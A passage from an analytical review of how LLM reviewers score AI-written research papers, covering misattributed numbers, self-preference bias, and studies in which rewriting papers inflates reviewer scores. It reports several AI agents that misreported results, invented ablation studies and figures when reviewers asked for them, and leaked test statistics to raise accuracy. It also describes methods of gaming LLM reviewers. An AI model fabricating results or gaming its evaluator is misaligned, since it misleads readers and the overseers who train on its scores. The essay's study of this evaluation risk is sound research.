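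Invented numbers account for a minority of these failures. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people trace 256 numerical claims from 18 of the same benchmark's submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

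A misattributed number is hard to spot in the text because it is a real number of a believable size. Access to the files isn't enough to catch it, since a check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second LLM judge regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed twice as many of them as the first judge had, so the figure of 114 failures depends partly on how strict the judge was.

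The ResearchArena experiment gives some idea of how much a text-only reviewer misses. The Stanford reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone, and the three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs.

| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Papers with underpowered experiments | Papers that do not match code or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
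| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 26% | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 41% | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 82% | 77% |

Claude Code's papers score 0.52 points higher than Codex's when reviewers see only the text, but only 0.09 higher when reviewers can also see the files. Codex's papers were more modest but far more often honest about what the agent had done, which reviewers can't tell from the manuscript alone. The comparison is confounded because the two sets of scores come from different reviewers and each agent also reviewed its own papers. A better test would give one reviewer the same papers with and without the files.

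Missing evidence does the most harm among the top-scoring papers. Suppose one draft in ten invents its results and always reports a strong one, while an honest draft gets a strong result one time in ten. Out of 100 drafts, 10 report an invented strong result and 9 report a real one. The dishonest tenth of the drafts therefore makes up more than half of those reporting strong results.

Agents can also catch such problems themselves. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), subordinate agents misreported results five times. The lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. The agents also dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. But an outside reviewer usually can't confirm that agents have done this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that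 83 per cent release their code but only 38 per cent release the random seeds and execution records needed to repeat a run.

### Preference for familiar text

LLM reviewers may also favour writing that resembles their own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) connected this to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Judges preferred the more predictable of two answers whether or not they had written it, and a model's own answers tend to be predictable to it. A reviewer with this preference would score model-written papers too generously, especially, in all probability, papers by its own model.

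But a judge might score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this objection to the usual way of measuring self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using tasks that a computer can grade. They counted how often an LLM judge said that code had passed a test it had failed. Eight of the twelve judges made this mistake significantly more often with their own code than with code by unrelated models. GPT-5 made it about 20 times as often. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

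A preference for familiar style doesn't seem enough to explain why a judge would get a test result wrong. Another explanation is that the model made the same mistake about the problem when it wrote the code and when it judged it. For research papers, this would be more serious than a preference for certain prose. A reviewer built on the same model as the author would tend to miss the mistakes that the author tends to make, and papers containing them would rise in the ranking.

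*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) casts doubt on the familiarity explanation. Its judges evaluated selections they had made, so there was no writing style to recognize. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, but labels stating who had made a selection did change the scores. Papers do have a writing style, so this result may not apply to them.

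The largest study of real peer review, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), also finds less favouritism than first appears. It covers more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine learning conferences. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviews that showed signs of LLM assistance scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra increase for LLM-assisted papers disappeared once the study controlled for paper quality. LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not an LLM had helped write them, and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak.

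So a reviewer with no preference for machine writing could still overrate a set of generated papers because so many of them are weak. Sharma and colleagues also had LLMs write reviews without human involvement, and the ratings in those reviews were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad. But the study can't rule out a preference for wholly generated papers, because it counted a paper as LLM-assisted if more than about 15 per cent of its text seemed to come from a model, and people may have done all the research behind such a paper.

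*LLM-REVal* makes the best attempt to isolate style in research papers. It used a model to reword human-written papers one paragraph at a time while keeping the content. After the model had reworded 40 per cent of the text, the average reviewer score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the same reviewer's 0.28-point preference for model-written papers over human-written ones. Some of the gain may be deserved, since clear writing is a merit and human reviewers reward it too. The rest is a level error if the papers being compared are equally polished, and a ranking error if they aren't.

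### Flaws that look the same whoever wrote the paper

There is also good reason to expect agreement to transfer. A missing comparison or a conclusion that the results don't support is the same flaw whether a person or a model wrote the paper. A reviewer that finds such flaws by reasoning about the content doesn't need information about the author.

Many flaws in generated papers are of this kind. Zhang and colleagues classed half of the ResearchArena papers as underpowered, for instance because they tested a method on a single small dataset or with only one random seed. A careful reader can usually see that from the text. Yamada and colleagues list underdeveloped ideas, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among The AI Scientist's common faults. In the table above, ranking the three agents from highest to lowest text-only score gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest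 rate of underpowered experiments. The scores don't follow the rates at which papers failed to match their files. A reviewer that notices visible flaws and misses hidden ones would be expected to produce this pattern, but the two rankings of three agents would match by chance one time in six.

LLM reviewers don't give every fluent paper a high score. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) used the LLM reviewer DeepReviewer to compare their paper-writing system with three earlier ones. The earlier systems' papers averaged 2.75, 3.25 and 3.30, and the new system's papers averaged 5.75. The new system starts from a published paper and its working code, so its papers could well be better. But when Miyai and colleagues inspected its work themselves, they found fabricated descriptions and misinterpreted results, and they warn that such fabrications are hard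 to detect. Telling a crude system from a competent one is also easier than a reviewer's task in training, where all the drafts come from one model and may share the same obvious flaws.

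## Do LLM reviewers overrate papers written by models?

We can only tell whether an LLM reviewer overrates a paper by comparing its score with an expert's score for the same paper. Testing whether it overrates papers because a model wrote them also requires checking how it scores human-written ones. GPT-5.1 scored ordinary ICLR submissions about three points higher than human reviewers did, so it would probably overrate generated papers too, even if it had no special preference for them.

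Few studies make both comparisons, and those that do cover few papers. They suggest some LLM reviewers badly overrate generated papers, while others show no sign of it on the few papers checked. None of the generated papers below came from a model trained on the reviewer's score.

### Human-written and model-written papers side by side

*LLM-REVal* makes the most direct comparison. It uses a single model, DeepSeek-R1, to simulate a whole conference. Three simulated reviewers score each paper, simulated authors reply, the reviewers score it again, and an area chair adds a seventh score. A paper is accepted if the average of the seven scores is at least 6.

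The researchers first tested this reviewer on 100 human-written submissions to ICLR 2025, made up of 50 rejected papers with official scores of 1 to 4 and 50 accepted papers with scores of 6 to 9. It got 73.7 per cent of the decisions right, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the human ones. Both figures would probably be lower on a normal mix of submissions, because leaving out borderline papers makes it easier to tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

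For the main experiment, the researchers took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write a matching paper from each submission's keywords.

| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Share accepted by the reviewer | 49% | 78% |
| Share of pairs with the higher score | 26% | 66% |

The acceptance rates make the preference look bigger than it is. The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance threshold of 6 falls between them, so a small shift in score moves many papers across it.

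The preference is a mistake only if the model-written papers aren't better. To find out, the researchers had people compare 15 of the pairs, with two annotators per pair. The published percentages work out at 17 judgments for the human-written paper, 10 for the model-written one and 3 ties. That is too few to show that people prefer the human-written papers, since annotators with no preference would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four. It is better evidence that people don't share the reviewer's preference. If each decisive judgment had a 60 per cent chance of going to the model-written paper, that paper would win 10 or fewer of the 27 only about 1 per cent of the time. (Both calculations treat the judgments as independent. Two judgments of the same pair aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

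The 15 pairs were also those where the reviewer favoured the model-written paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. A noisy reviewer's mistakes in favour of model-written papers will be concentrated in such pairs, so these pairs exaggerate how much the reviewer overrates model-written papers in general.

Other features of the test probably made the overrating look smaller than it was. The researchers disguised the human-written papers by removing their figures and appendices, which may have lost those papers some votes. The annotators also didn't know that a model had predicted the results in the generated papers instead of measuring them, and they would presumably have rejected those papers outright if they had known. Six of the 13 annotators had never reviewed a paper before, and three were co-authors of the study.

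The annotators chose between papers and didn't score them, so the test can't show by how many points the reviewer overrates model-written work. No one asked people to compare the reworded human papers with the originals, so it is also unknown how much of the reworded papers' 0.25-point gain was deserved.

### Did the revised papers deserve their higher scores?

*LLM-REVal* also had a model revise the papers that scored below 6, following the reviewer's comments. The 22 low-scoring model-written papers gained 0.30 points on average. Some of this gain is probably luck. A paper can score below 6 because the reviewer happened to score it harshly that time, and its score would then tend to rise on a second review even without revision.

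Scores from other models help to separate luck from improvement, because those models had no part in choosing the 22 papers.

| Reviewer | Before revision | After revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (chose the papers) | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

The average gain for the other three models was about 0.10, a third of DeepSeek-R1's. The difference may be due to chance, or it may be because the revisions answered DeepSeek-R1's own criticisms, which the other models might not have made.

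People did confirm many of the improvements. Two co-authors checked the complaints that the reviewer had made about the original papers and dropped after revision. They agreed that the text had improved on 81 of these 117 points, or 69 per cent. On the other 36, the reviewer stopped complaining although the two checkers did not both see an improvement. The paper's headline figure is lower, at 47 per cent, because it also counts complaints that the reviewer repeated. (It gives the total as 174 issues, but the counts in its appendix add up to 194, which would make it 42 per cent.)

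A few human-written papers never reached a score of 6, even after five revisions. Many of the low-scoring human-written papers dealt with bias, risk or other critical subjects, and the researchers conclude that LLM reviewers undervalue such work. If so, the reviewer's preference for model-written papers would come partly from underrating human ones. But the evidence for this is thin, because ICLR's human reviewers had given the papers that never reached a 6 about 5 out of 10, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the original versions an average of 5.49.

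### Three reviewers at one conference

At Agents4Science, three LLM reviewers scored the same 253 submissions on a scale of 1 to 6, using the same instructions, which had been tuned beforehand on ICLR papers. Many of the submissions were joint work by people and AI. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, submitting authors said that AI had done at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage for 23 per cent of submissions, and more than half at every stage for 57 per cent.

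| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's average score is almost two points higher than GPT-5's on the same papers, so at least one of them scores papers much too high or too low. Tuning for correlation with human scores could not have prevented this, because correlation does not measure leniency. In one review, Gemini called a submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results.

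The distances in the last column are absolute, so they don't directly show whether the reviewers were too generous or too strict. But only papers with an average LLM score of at least 4.0 went to an expert, and that narrows down where the experts' average must lie:

- The three LLM reviewers together averaged at least 4.0 on the 79 papers. Their combined average can't be further from the experts' average than the mean of the three distances, which is 1.58. So the experts averaged at least 2.4.
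- Gemini can't have averaged more than 6, the top of the scale. If it never scored a paper lower than the expert did, the experts averaged at most 6 minus 2.73, or about 3.3. A few exceptions would raise this limit slightly.

The three reviewers combined therefore overrated these papers by somewhere between 0.7 and 1.6 points on average.

This doesn't mean that they overrated the submissions as a whole, because the 79 papers reached the experts by scoring well. The combined score has a mean of 3.2 across all 253 papers. Suppose that mean is correct, and that each score is the paper's quality plus random error, with a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality. Then, on average, only a quarter of a paper's lead over the mean is real. A paper that scores 4.4 is 1.2 points above the mean, so its expected quality is only 3.5, which is 0.9 points below its score. A panel with no overall bias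 could therefore produce the gap at Agents4Science.

Gemini's high scores are harder to explain this way. They averaged 4.23 across all 253 papers, while the experts' scores averaged at most about 3.3 on the 79 that made the cut. Unless the experts would have scored the rest higher, Gemini overrated the whole set by about a point or more. The same comparison gives no evidence that GPT-5 or Claude overrated the papers, as their averages over the whole set were 2.30 and 3.0.

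Even Gemini's error may be unrelated to AI authorship. Its scores on the ICLR papers used for tuning would show whether it overrated human-written papers as much. To measure overrating across all the submissions, the organizers would have needed to send experts a random sample of the other 174 papers. They would also have needed two experts per paper to measure how much experts disagree. They have published the submissions and reviews, so anyone can work out the direction of the differences on the 79 papers.

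But for anyone who uses reviewer scores to choose papers, the inflated scores of the chosen papers are the ones that matter. Choosing the top third of submissions is a mild form of best-of-n selection, and here it was enough to put the chosen papers' scores at least 0.7 points above the experts' scores.

### The AI Scientist's papers

The Automated Reviewer does not routinely give generated papers high scores. Yamada and colleagues used it to score 269 papers from an earlier version of The AI Scientist, which starts from human-written code. Four language models wrote the papers on three topics, and the average score for each combination of model and topic was between 1.1 and 3.4 out of 10. No paper scored above 5, a borderline accept.

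Yamada and colleagues report that they ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and GPT-4o second after reading the papers, and that the scores support this ranking. Claude's papers did score highest on every topic, but DeepSeek Coder's averaged slightly higher than GPT-4o's on two of the three.

The average reviewer score rises steadily with the model's release date, which Yamada and colleagues interpret as a sign that the papers are improving. Overrating every paper by the same amount would not distort this trend, but scores could rise without better research if the reviewer overrated papers more as models became more fluent or better at making weak results sound convincing. To rule this out, experts would have to score papers from several points along the trend, and the only expert scores available are for three papers from the later version of the system.

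Those three papers were submitted to a workshop on failures in applied deep learning that accepted 70 per cent of its submissions. The system had generated 161 ideas and 37 complete drafts. People chose the three from these by checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code ran properly and the formatting was sound. Because they did not choose by reviewer score, the papers count as unoptimized with respect to the Automated Reviewer.

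| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Automated Reviewer, conference standard | Automated Reviewer, workshop standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7 and 6 (accept) | Reject | Accept |
| Label noise | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Pest detection | 3, 7 and 4 (reject) | Reject | Reject |

With its usual instructions, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the standard for a major conference, and the team agreed after reading them. When Yamada and colleagues adjusted the instructions to suit a workshop, it passed only the paper that the workshop passed. These results show no sign of overrating, but three papers are very little evidence, since a reviewer that passed one of them at random would match the workshop a third of the time. The match is stronger evidence if the team settled the new instructions before learning the workshop's decisions.

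Miyai and colleagues used DeepReviewer, a different LLM reviewer, to score three public papers from this version of The AI Scientist, presumably the same three. Its scores were also low, between 2.50 and 3.25 out of 10. The AI Scientist team gave the pest detection paper 2 out of 10 by conference standards.

Expert scores are an unreliable measure of quality for papers like these. The workshop reviewers' scores for the pest detection paper ranged from a clear rejection to a 7. In the accepted paper, a fault in the code meant that about 57 per cent of the test examples were also in the training set, so its accuracy figures may be unreliable. The team found this by inspecting the code, while the workshop reviewers mainly criticised the paper for not justifying its central idea and for testing it too narrowly. An LLM reviewer could therefore agree perfectly with these experts and still overrate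 the paper.

Yamada and colleagues examined one of the earlier papers closely and judged that its most serious weaknesses took some knowledge of the field to spot, and that the Automated Reviewer had only partly caught them. That paper also described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3 per cent improvement.

### A lenient reviewer or a shared bias?

In these results, how high a paper scores depends heavily on the reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores at Agents4Science were far too high, while GPT-5 gave the same papers an average of 2.30, and both the Automated Reviewer and DeepReviewer rated The AI Scientist's papers poorly. Switching reviewers or adjusting a reviewer's threshold can fix this kind of error.

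Other LLM reviewers could also favor machine-written papers. *LLM-REVal* repeated its comparison with other models as reviewers on three of its ten topics.

| Reviewer | Human-written | Model-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

All three reviewers preferred the model-written papers. DeepSeek models wrote those papers, but Gemini favored them by the widest margin, so a preference for text from the reviewer's own model family can't be the whole explanation. However, the comparison covers only about 30 pairs, the model-written papers all came from the same system, and no person checked the pairs. The reviewers may be responding to something experts would also value, such as clear writing.

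The three LLM reviewers at Agents4Science had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another, close to the 0.49 between GPT-5.1 and Claude on human-written ICLR papers. LLM reviewers therefore seem to agree about as much on AI-led papers as on human-written ones. The correlation can't show whether they agree because they recognize quality or because they share preferences unrelated to it.

The best-supported shared weakness is that text-only reviewers can't verify the experiments, and combining several reviewers doesn't help. People who read only the manuscript have the same problem, as the workshop paper with the contaminated test set shows. Comparing LLM scores with expert scores will miss such errors unless the experts also see the code and logs.

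Most of these comparisons involve models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write better papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, gave newer agents research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' results. The rejections suggest that experts are still hard to satisfy, but they are evidence of overrating only if an LLM reviewer has scored the same work more favourably.

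### Choosing among drafts from one system

During training, a policy learns from comparisons between its own drafts, so the most useful evidence would come from having experts and an LLM reviewer rank papers by the same system. In the Jr. AI Scientist study, which offers a little of this evidence, Miyai and colleagues had their system write 18 papers, six extending each of three published papers. For each group of six, an author who knew the original paper well read the drafts, checked the results and code, and picked the best.

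DeepReviewer's scores averaged 5.30 across all 18 papers and 5.75 across the three the author chose (6, 5 and 6.25), so they roughly agreed with the author's choices overall. But in the group extending LoCoOp, a method that helps image classifiers notice pictures from unfamiliar categories, the author chose a paper with a score of 6 over others with 6.25 and 6.50. Best-of-six selection with DeepReviewer would have picked the paper with 6.50, yet Miyai and colleagues found more made-up numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers when they examined them.

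This is a ranking error among the top scores, the kind that does the most damage in training. The evidence is one group of six papers and the judgment of a researcher on the project, so it can't show how common such errors are.

The study can't show whether 5.75 was too high, because the team checked the three chosen papers for false or misleading statements but did not judge whether they deserved acceptance. Two of the three described extra experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions forbade this. These were side analyses rather than main results, which makes them easy to overlook. The team had also submitted papers by an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, which rejected them. The LLM reviewers there praised the technical work but criticized the small gains and the lack of comparisons with other methods.

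Jr. AI Scientist's papers were also optimized to some extent. Its writing agent revised each draft in response to comments from The AI Scientist's LLM reviewers, which were built on GPT-4o. DeepReviewer was not one of these reviewers, but it may reward some of the same features in a paper.

During development, Miyai and colleagues saw two ways for such a system to produce results that look better than they are. One arose when the coding agent was working on telling images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The agent often adjusted its scores using statistics from a whole test batch. Each batch contained only known or only unknown images, so these statistics gave away information about the answer and raised the measured accuracy without improving the method. Someone who knows the field would spot the mistake in the code at once, but a reviewer who sees only the paper has to rely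 on its description of the method.

The other came from the reviews. When an LLM reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the paper's score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data didn't stop it. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the real results reduced the fabrication more but didn't eliminate it.

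## Can a reviewer's score rise when the research does not improve?

Rewriting experiments test whether an LLM reviewer's score changes when only the write-up does. Researchers have a language model rewrite a finished paper without running new experiments, then give both versions to the same reviewer. The underlying research is identical, so a consistent difference in score must come from the presentation or from something the rewriting model made up. Comparing the scores of human-written and model-written papers can't show which difference the reviewer responds to, because those papers differ in ideas, experiments and writing.

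A policy trained with GRPO could learn to raise its score by presenting the same results more attractively, because GRPO favours the higher-scoring draft even if the research is no better. Wording is also much easier to change than results. A rewriting experiment shows that the reviewer would reward these changes, but not that a policy would learn them. The extra points are a mistake only if experts wouldn't award them too.

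The studies below are about text that any reader can see, not the instructions to LLM reviewers that some authors have hidden in their papers. Most conferences forbid such hidden instructions.

### A single rewrite

Baumann and colleagues ran the experiment on the same 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers that they used to compare LLM and human scores. They gave a language model each paper and an LLM review of it, and the model rewrote the whole paper once to try to raise its score. They tested all 24 combinations of two rewriting models, four sets of instructions and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Because the papers were not chosen for low scores, regression to the mean can't explain the gain.

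The rewriting model ran no experiments, but it changed what some papers claimed. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers that had gained at least a point and found mostly stylistic changes. But one paper had acquired an ablation study with invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. Some of the 0.45-point gain may therefore come from the reviewer believing false additions, which is a worse failure than liking the style, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

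The papers also became more alike after rewriting, as the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues warn that scientific writing could converge on whatever LLM reviewers reward. But a model that rewrites 60 papers will leave traces of its own style in all of them, whatever the reviewer rewards. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed a second set of papers rewritten without the aim of a higher score.

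### Revising until the score goes up

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) put tighter limits on the rewriting and let it run for longer. Their rewriting model revised more than 500 recent preprints. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. It could reword the descriptions of methods and results if the facts stayed the same, and it could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. For up to eight rounds, it read the reviews, revised the paper and received three new reviews. The system kept a revision only if the reviews had improved. This process optimized the papers against the reviewer without changing any model's weights.

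Yang and colleagues also validated their three reviewers in the usual way, on 64 human-written ICLR papers. The reviewers' scores correlated with the average human score at 0.58 to 0.61. The last column below gives the difference between the average scores of accepted and rejected papers in that validation.

| Reviewer | Score before revision | Score after | Gain | Accepted minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
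| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 1.17 |

Revising the presentation raised these reviewers' scores by 1.21 points on average, about the difference between a typical rejected paper and a typical accepted one. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different papers. The scores rose even though the same reviewers showed moderate agreement with humans on ordinary papers.

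If the final score comes from the same reviews used to pick the best of several revisions, luck alone would raise it slightly. Claude Sonnet 4's repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so with three reviews per version and eight versions to choose from, luck would add about 0.23 points. It would add less for the other two reviewers.

Yang and colleagues compared their system with weaker methods on a subset of the papers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues raised scores by 0.33 points, an agent that revised the paper for eight rounds raised them by 0.90, and the full system raised them by 1.53. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were 0.25, 0.55 and 1.02 points. The agent received as many reviews as the full system but did not reject revisions that the reviewer rated lower. That difference probably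 explains part of the full system's advantage, though the agent also had a narrower set of edits to choose from.

Three annotators compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers, without knowing which was which, to check whether the scientific content had stayed the same. By the study's threshold, it had in 20 of the 30 pairs. The experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2 for preservation, but the main claims scored 0.97. Yang and colleagues regard the changed claims as a matter of framing, but a careful expert might penalize a paper for claiming more on the same evidence. The annotators did not rate the papers' quality, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have preferred the revised versions.

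The study's main example has a similar ambiguity. The score of a paper that tested five methods on two datasets rose from 3 to 6 out of 10 after revision. The first review criticized the paper for using only two datasets. The second praised the same two datasets as complementary and criticized their number more mildly. This change looks like a mistake. The second review also dropped the criticism that the paper had no analysis of computational cost, which Yang and colleagues count as another success for the revision. But the revision had added such an analysis to the discussion, so dropping the criticism was reasonable if the analysis was correct.

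When a paper's weaknesses were missing experiments, changes to its presentation usually stopped raising its score at around 5.0 to 5.5, so the reviewers were still responding to the research to some extent.

### Rewriting only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of 40 rejected ICLR papers, 40 rejected Agents4Science papers and 20 papers from *Nature Communications*. The abstract is about 3.5 per cent of the text in conference papers. They ran five rounds of best-of-n selection. In each round, a model proposed several new abstracts, an LLM reviewer scored the paper with each one, and the highest-scoring abstract became the starting point for the next round.

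Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash as reviewers. For each paper, they compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the rewritten version, and counted a success if the scores rose significantly. About 38 per cent of the 80 rejected papers met this test with at least one of three styles of rewriting. With a 5 per cent error rate and three attempts per paper, chance could account for at most 15 per cent, so the effect is real for many of the papers. They also report that scores rose by some amount for more than 60 per cent of papers, but this is much weaker evidence, because scores often rise slightly by chance when a paper gets three attempts.

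Among the successes, the average gain was 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini and 1.31 with Gemini. These averages leave out the other 62 per cent of papers. If those papers gained nothing, the average over all 80 would be about 0.3 points for GPT 5.4 Mini and 0.5 for Gemini, close to what Baumann and colleagues found for a single rewrite of the whole paper. Scores for the *Nature Communications* papers were harder to inflate. Gemini had four successes out of 20 and GPT 5.4 Mini had one, which is the number expected by chance alone.

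The study states precisely what it means for a rewrite to leave a paper's merit unchanged. If V(x) is the score that a consensus of experts would give to paper x, then a rewritten version x′ is allowed only if

|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is small enough to be lost in the ordinary noise of peer review. But Li, Zhang and colleagues never measured V. They assumed that changing only the abstract would keep the experts' score about the same. For one style of rewriting, the rewriting model also checked that its new abstract meant the same as the old one. Another style deliberately exaggerated the paper's contribution, which experts might well have marked down. The study warns that inflated LLM reviews could sway the people who make the final decision, but it reports no experiment on this.

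Faithful rewriting succeeded more often on the human-written ICLR papers than on the Agents4Science papers, which the study classes as AI-generated. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI-written papers may already be closer to what an LLM reviewer scores highly. If so, a policy has less to gain from style than these experiments on human-written papers imply. The pattern reversed for exaggeration, at least among papers with low initial scores, where the scores of AI-written papers were easier to inflate.

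### What kind of rewriting changes the score

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote papers in opposite directions, whereas the studies discussed so far all aimed for higher scores. The sample was 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly over the range of human ratings, and each rewrite changed one feature of the presentation. For example, one version stated the paper's novelty assertively and another stated it cautiously. The same model rewrote both versions, so machine rewriting itself can't explain a difference in their scores.

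Two models did the rewriting and five reviewed the results: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the average change from the original score.

| Feature of the presentation | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
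| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

In individual combinations of models, emphasizing the evidence raised the score by as much as 0.93 points, and claiming novelty cautiously lowered it by as much as 0.73. The difference in emphasis on the evidence also changed the share of reviews recommending acceptance by 13 percentage points.

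Machine rewriting didn't raise scores by itself. The average change across all twelve kinds of rewrite was close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the rewritten papers about 0.2 points below the originals. The reviewers responded mainly to how strongly a paper presented its evidence and claims. Caution about novelty lowered scores more than assertiveness raised them. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for dropping caveats, including those that an honest account of its experiments requires.

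Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, instructing the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high scores and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. This lowered the average score of the rewritten papers by 1.36 points but did not make the reviewers less sensitive to presentation, so the ranking error remained. The score difference for emphasis on the evidence rose from 0.46 points under the standard prompt to 0.72 under the strict one, although the effect of the prompt varied between reviewers.

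Applying all six stronger versions at once raised scores by an average of 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. A second attempt worked no better when the rewriting model read a review first. Yang and colleagues got large gains from feedback, but in this experiment the review came from the rewriting model itself, and nobody discarded versions that scored worse. Both results make sense if the gains come mostly from keeping what the target reviewer prefers, which is also what best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning do.

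Li, Wang and colleagues used a weaker check on content than Yang and colleagues did. The rewriting models were told to preserve the methods, values and findings, and a program checked that items such as citations, equations and code were intact. The models could still change captions, tables and the discussion of results. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test how human reviewers respond to the same rewrites, so people may also mark down a paper that understates its evidence.

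### Papers with invented results

In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had a model write papers with invented results, then gave them to LLM reviewers calibrated on 200 ICLR 2025 papers. The reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of the invented papers, depending on the setup. An author could defend a higher score for a rewritten paper by saying that it explains real research better, but these papers had no real research to explain.

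Some of these acceptances are excusable, because a manuscript alone can't prove that an experiment took place. But the reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score. Yang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in their revised papers, where the criticisms became more severe in 15.8 per cent of the rounds in which the overall score rose.

No human reviewers scored the invented papers, so it is unknown how many of them human reviewers would have accepted. *BadScientist* shows that LLM reviewers can pass worthless papers, but it doesn't measure the effect of optimizing papers against those reviewers, because the model that wrote the papers never saw any reviewer feedback.

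### How much credit does clearer writing deserve?

The main objection to the rewriting studies, and to *LLM-REVal*'s test with reworded papers, is that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. Conference review forms include a rating for presentation.

Baumann and colleagues reply that their rewrites added no experiments, and that unsupervised rewriting exposes authors to accusations of plagiarism and misconduct. Both points are fair, but neither shows how much of the score gain was undeserved. Three other results offer some indirect evidence on that question.

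When Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstract, the reviewers' ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than their ratings for presentation, even though a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. Li, Wang and colleagues likewise found that changes in the overall score mostly followed the ratings for contribution and soundness. This suggests that the reviewers scored better presentation as better science. However, some of the reviewers in the second study gave nearly every version of a paper the same presentation rating, so changes in the overall score could hardly have followed it. A clear abstract can also help a reader see that an experiment was sound all along.

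Ordinary polishing did little. Yang and colleagues found that rounds with local polishing produced an accepted revision 28 per cent of the time, slightly below the overall rate of 31 per cent, while rounds that changed how the paper compared itself with earlier work did so 49 per cent of the time. Li, Wang and colleagues found that making the language simpler or more complex also had almost no effect. Smoother prose is therefore a poor explanation for the gains. A better comparison with earlier work is useful to readers, though, and a human reviewer might reward it too.

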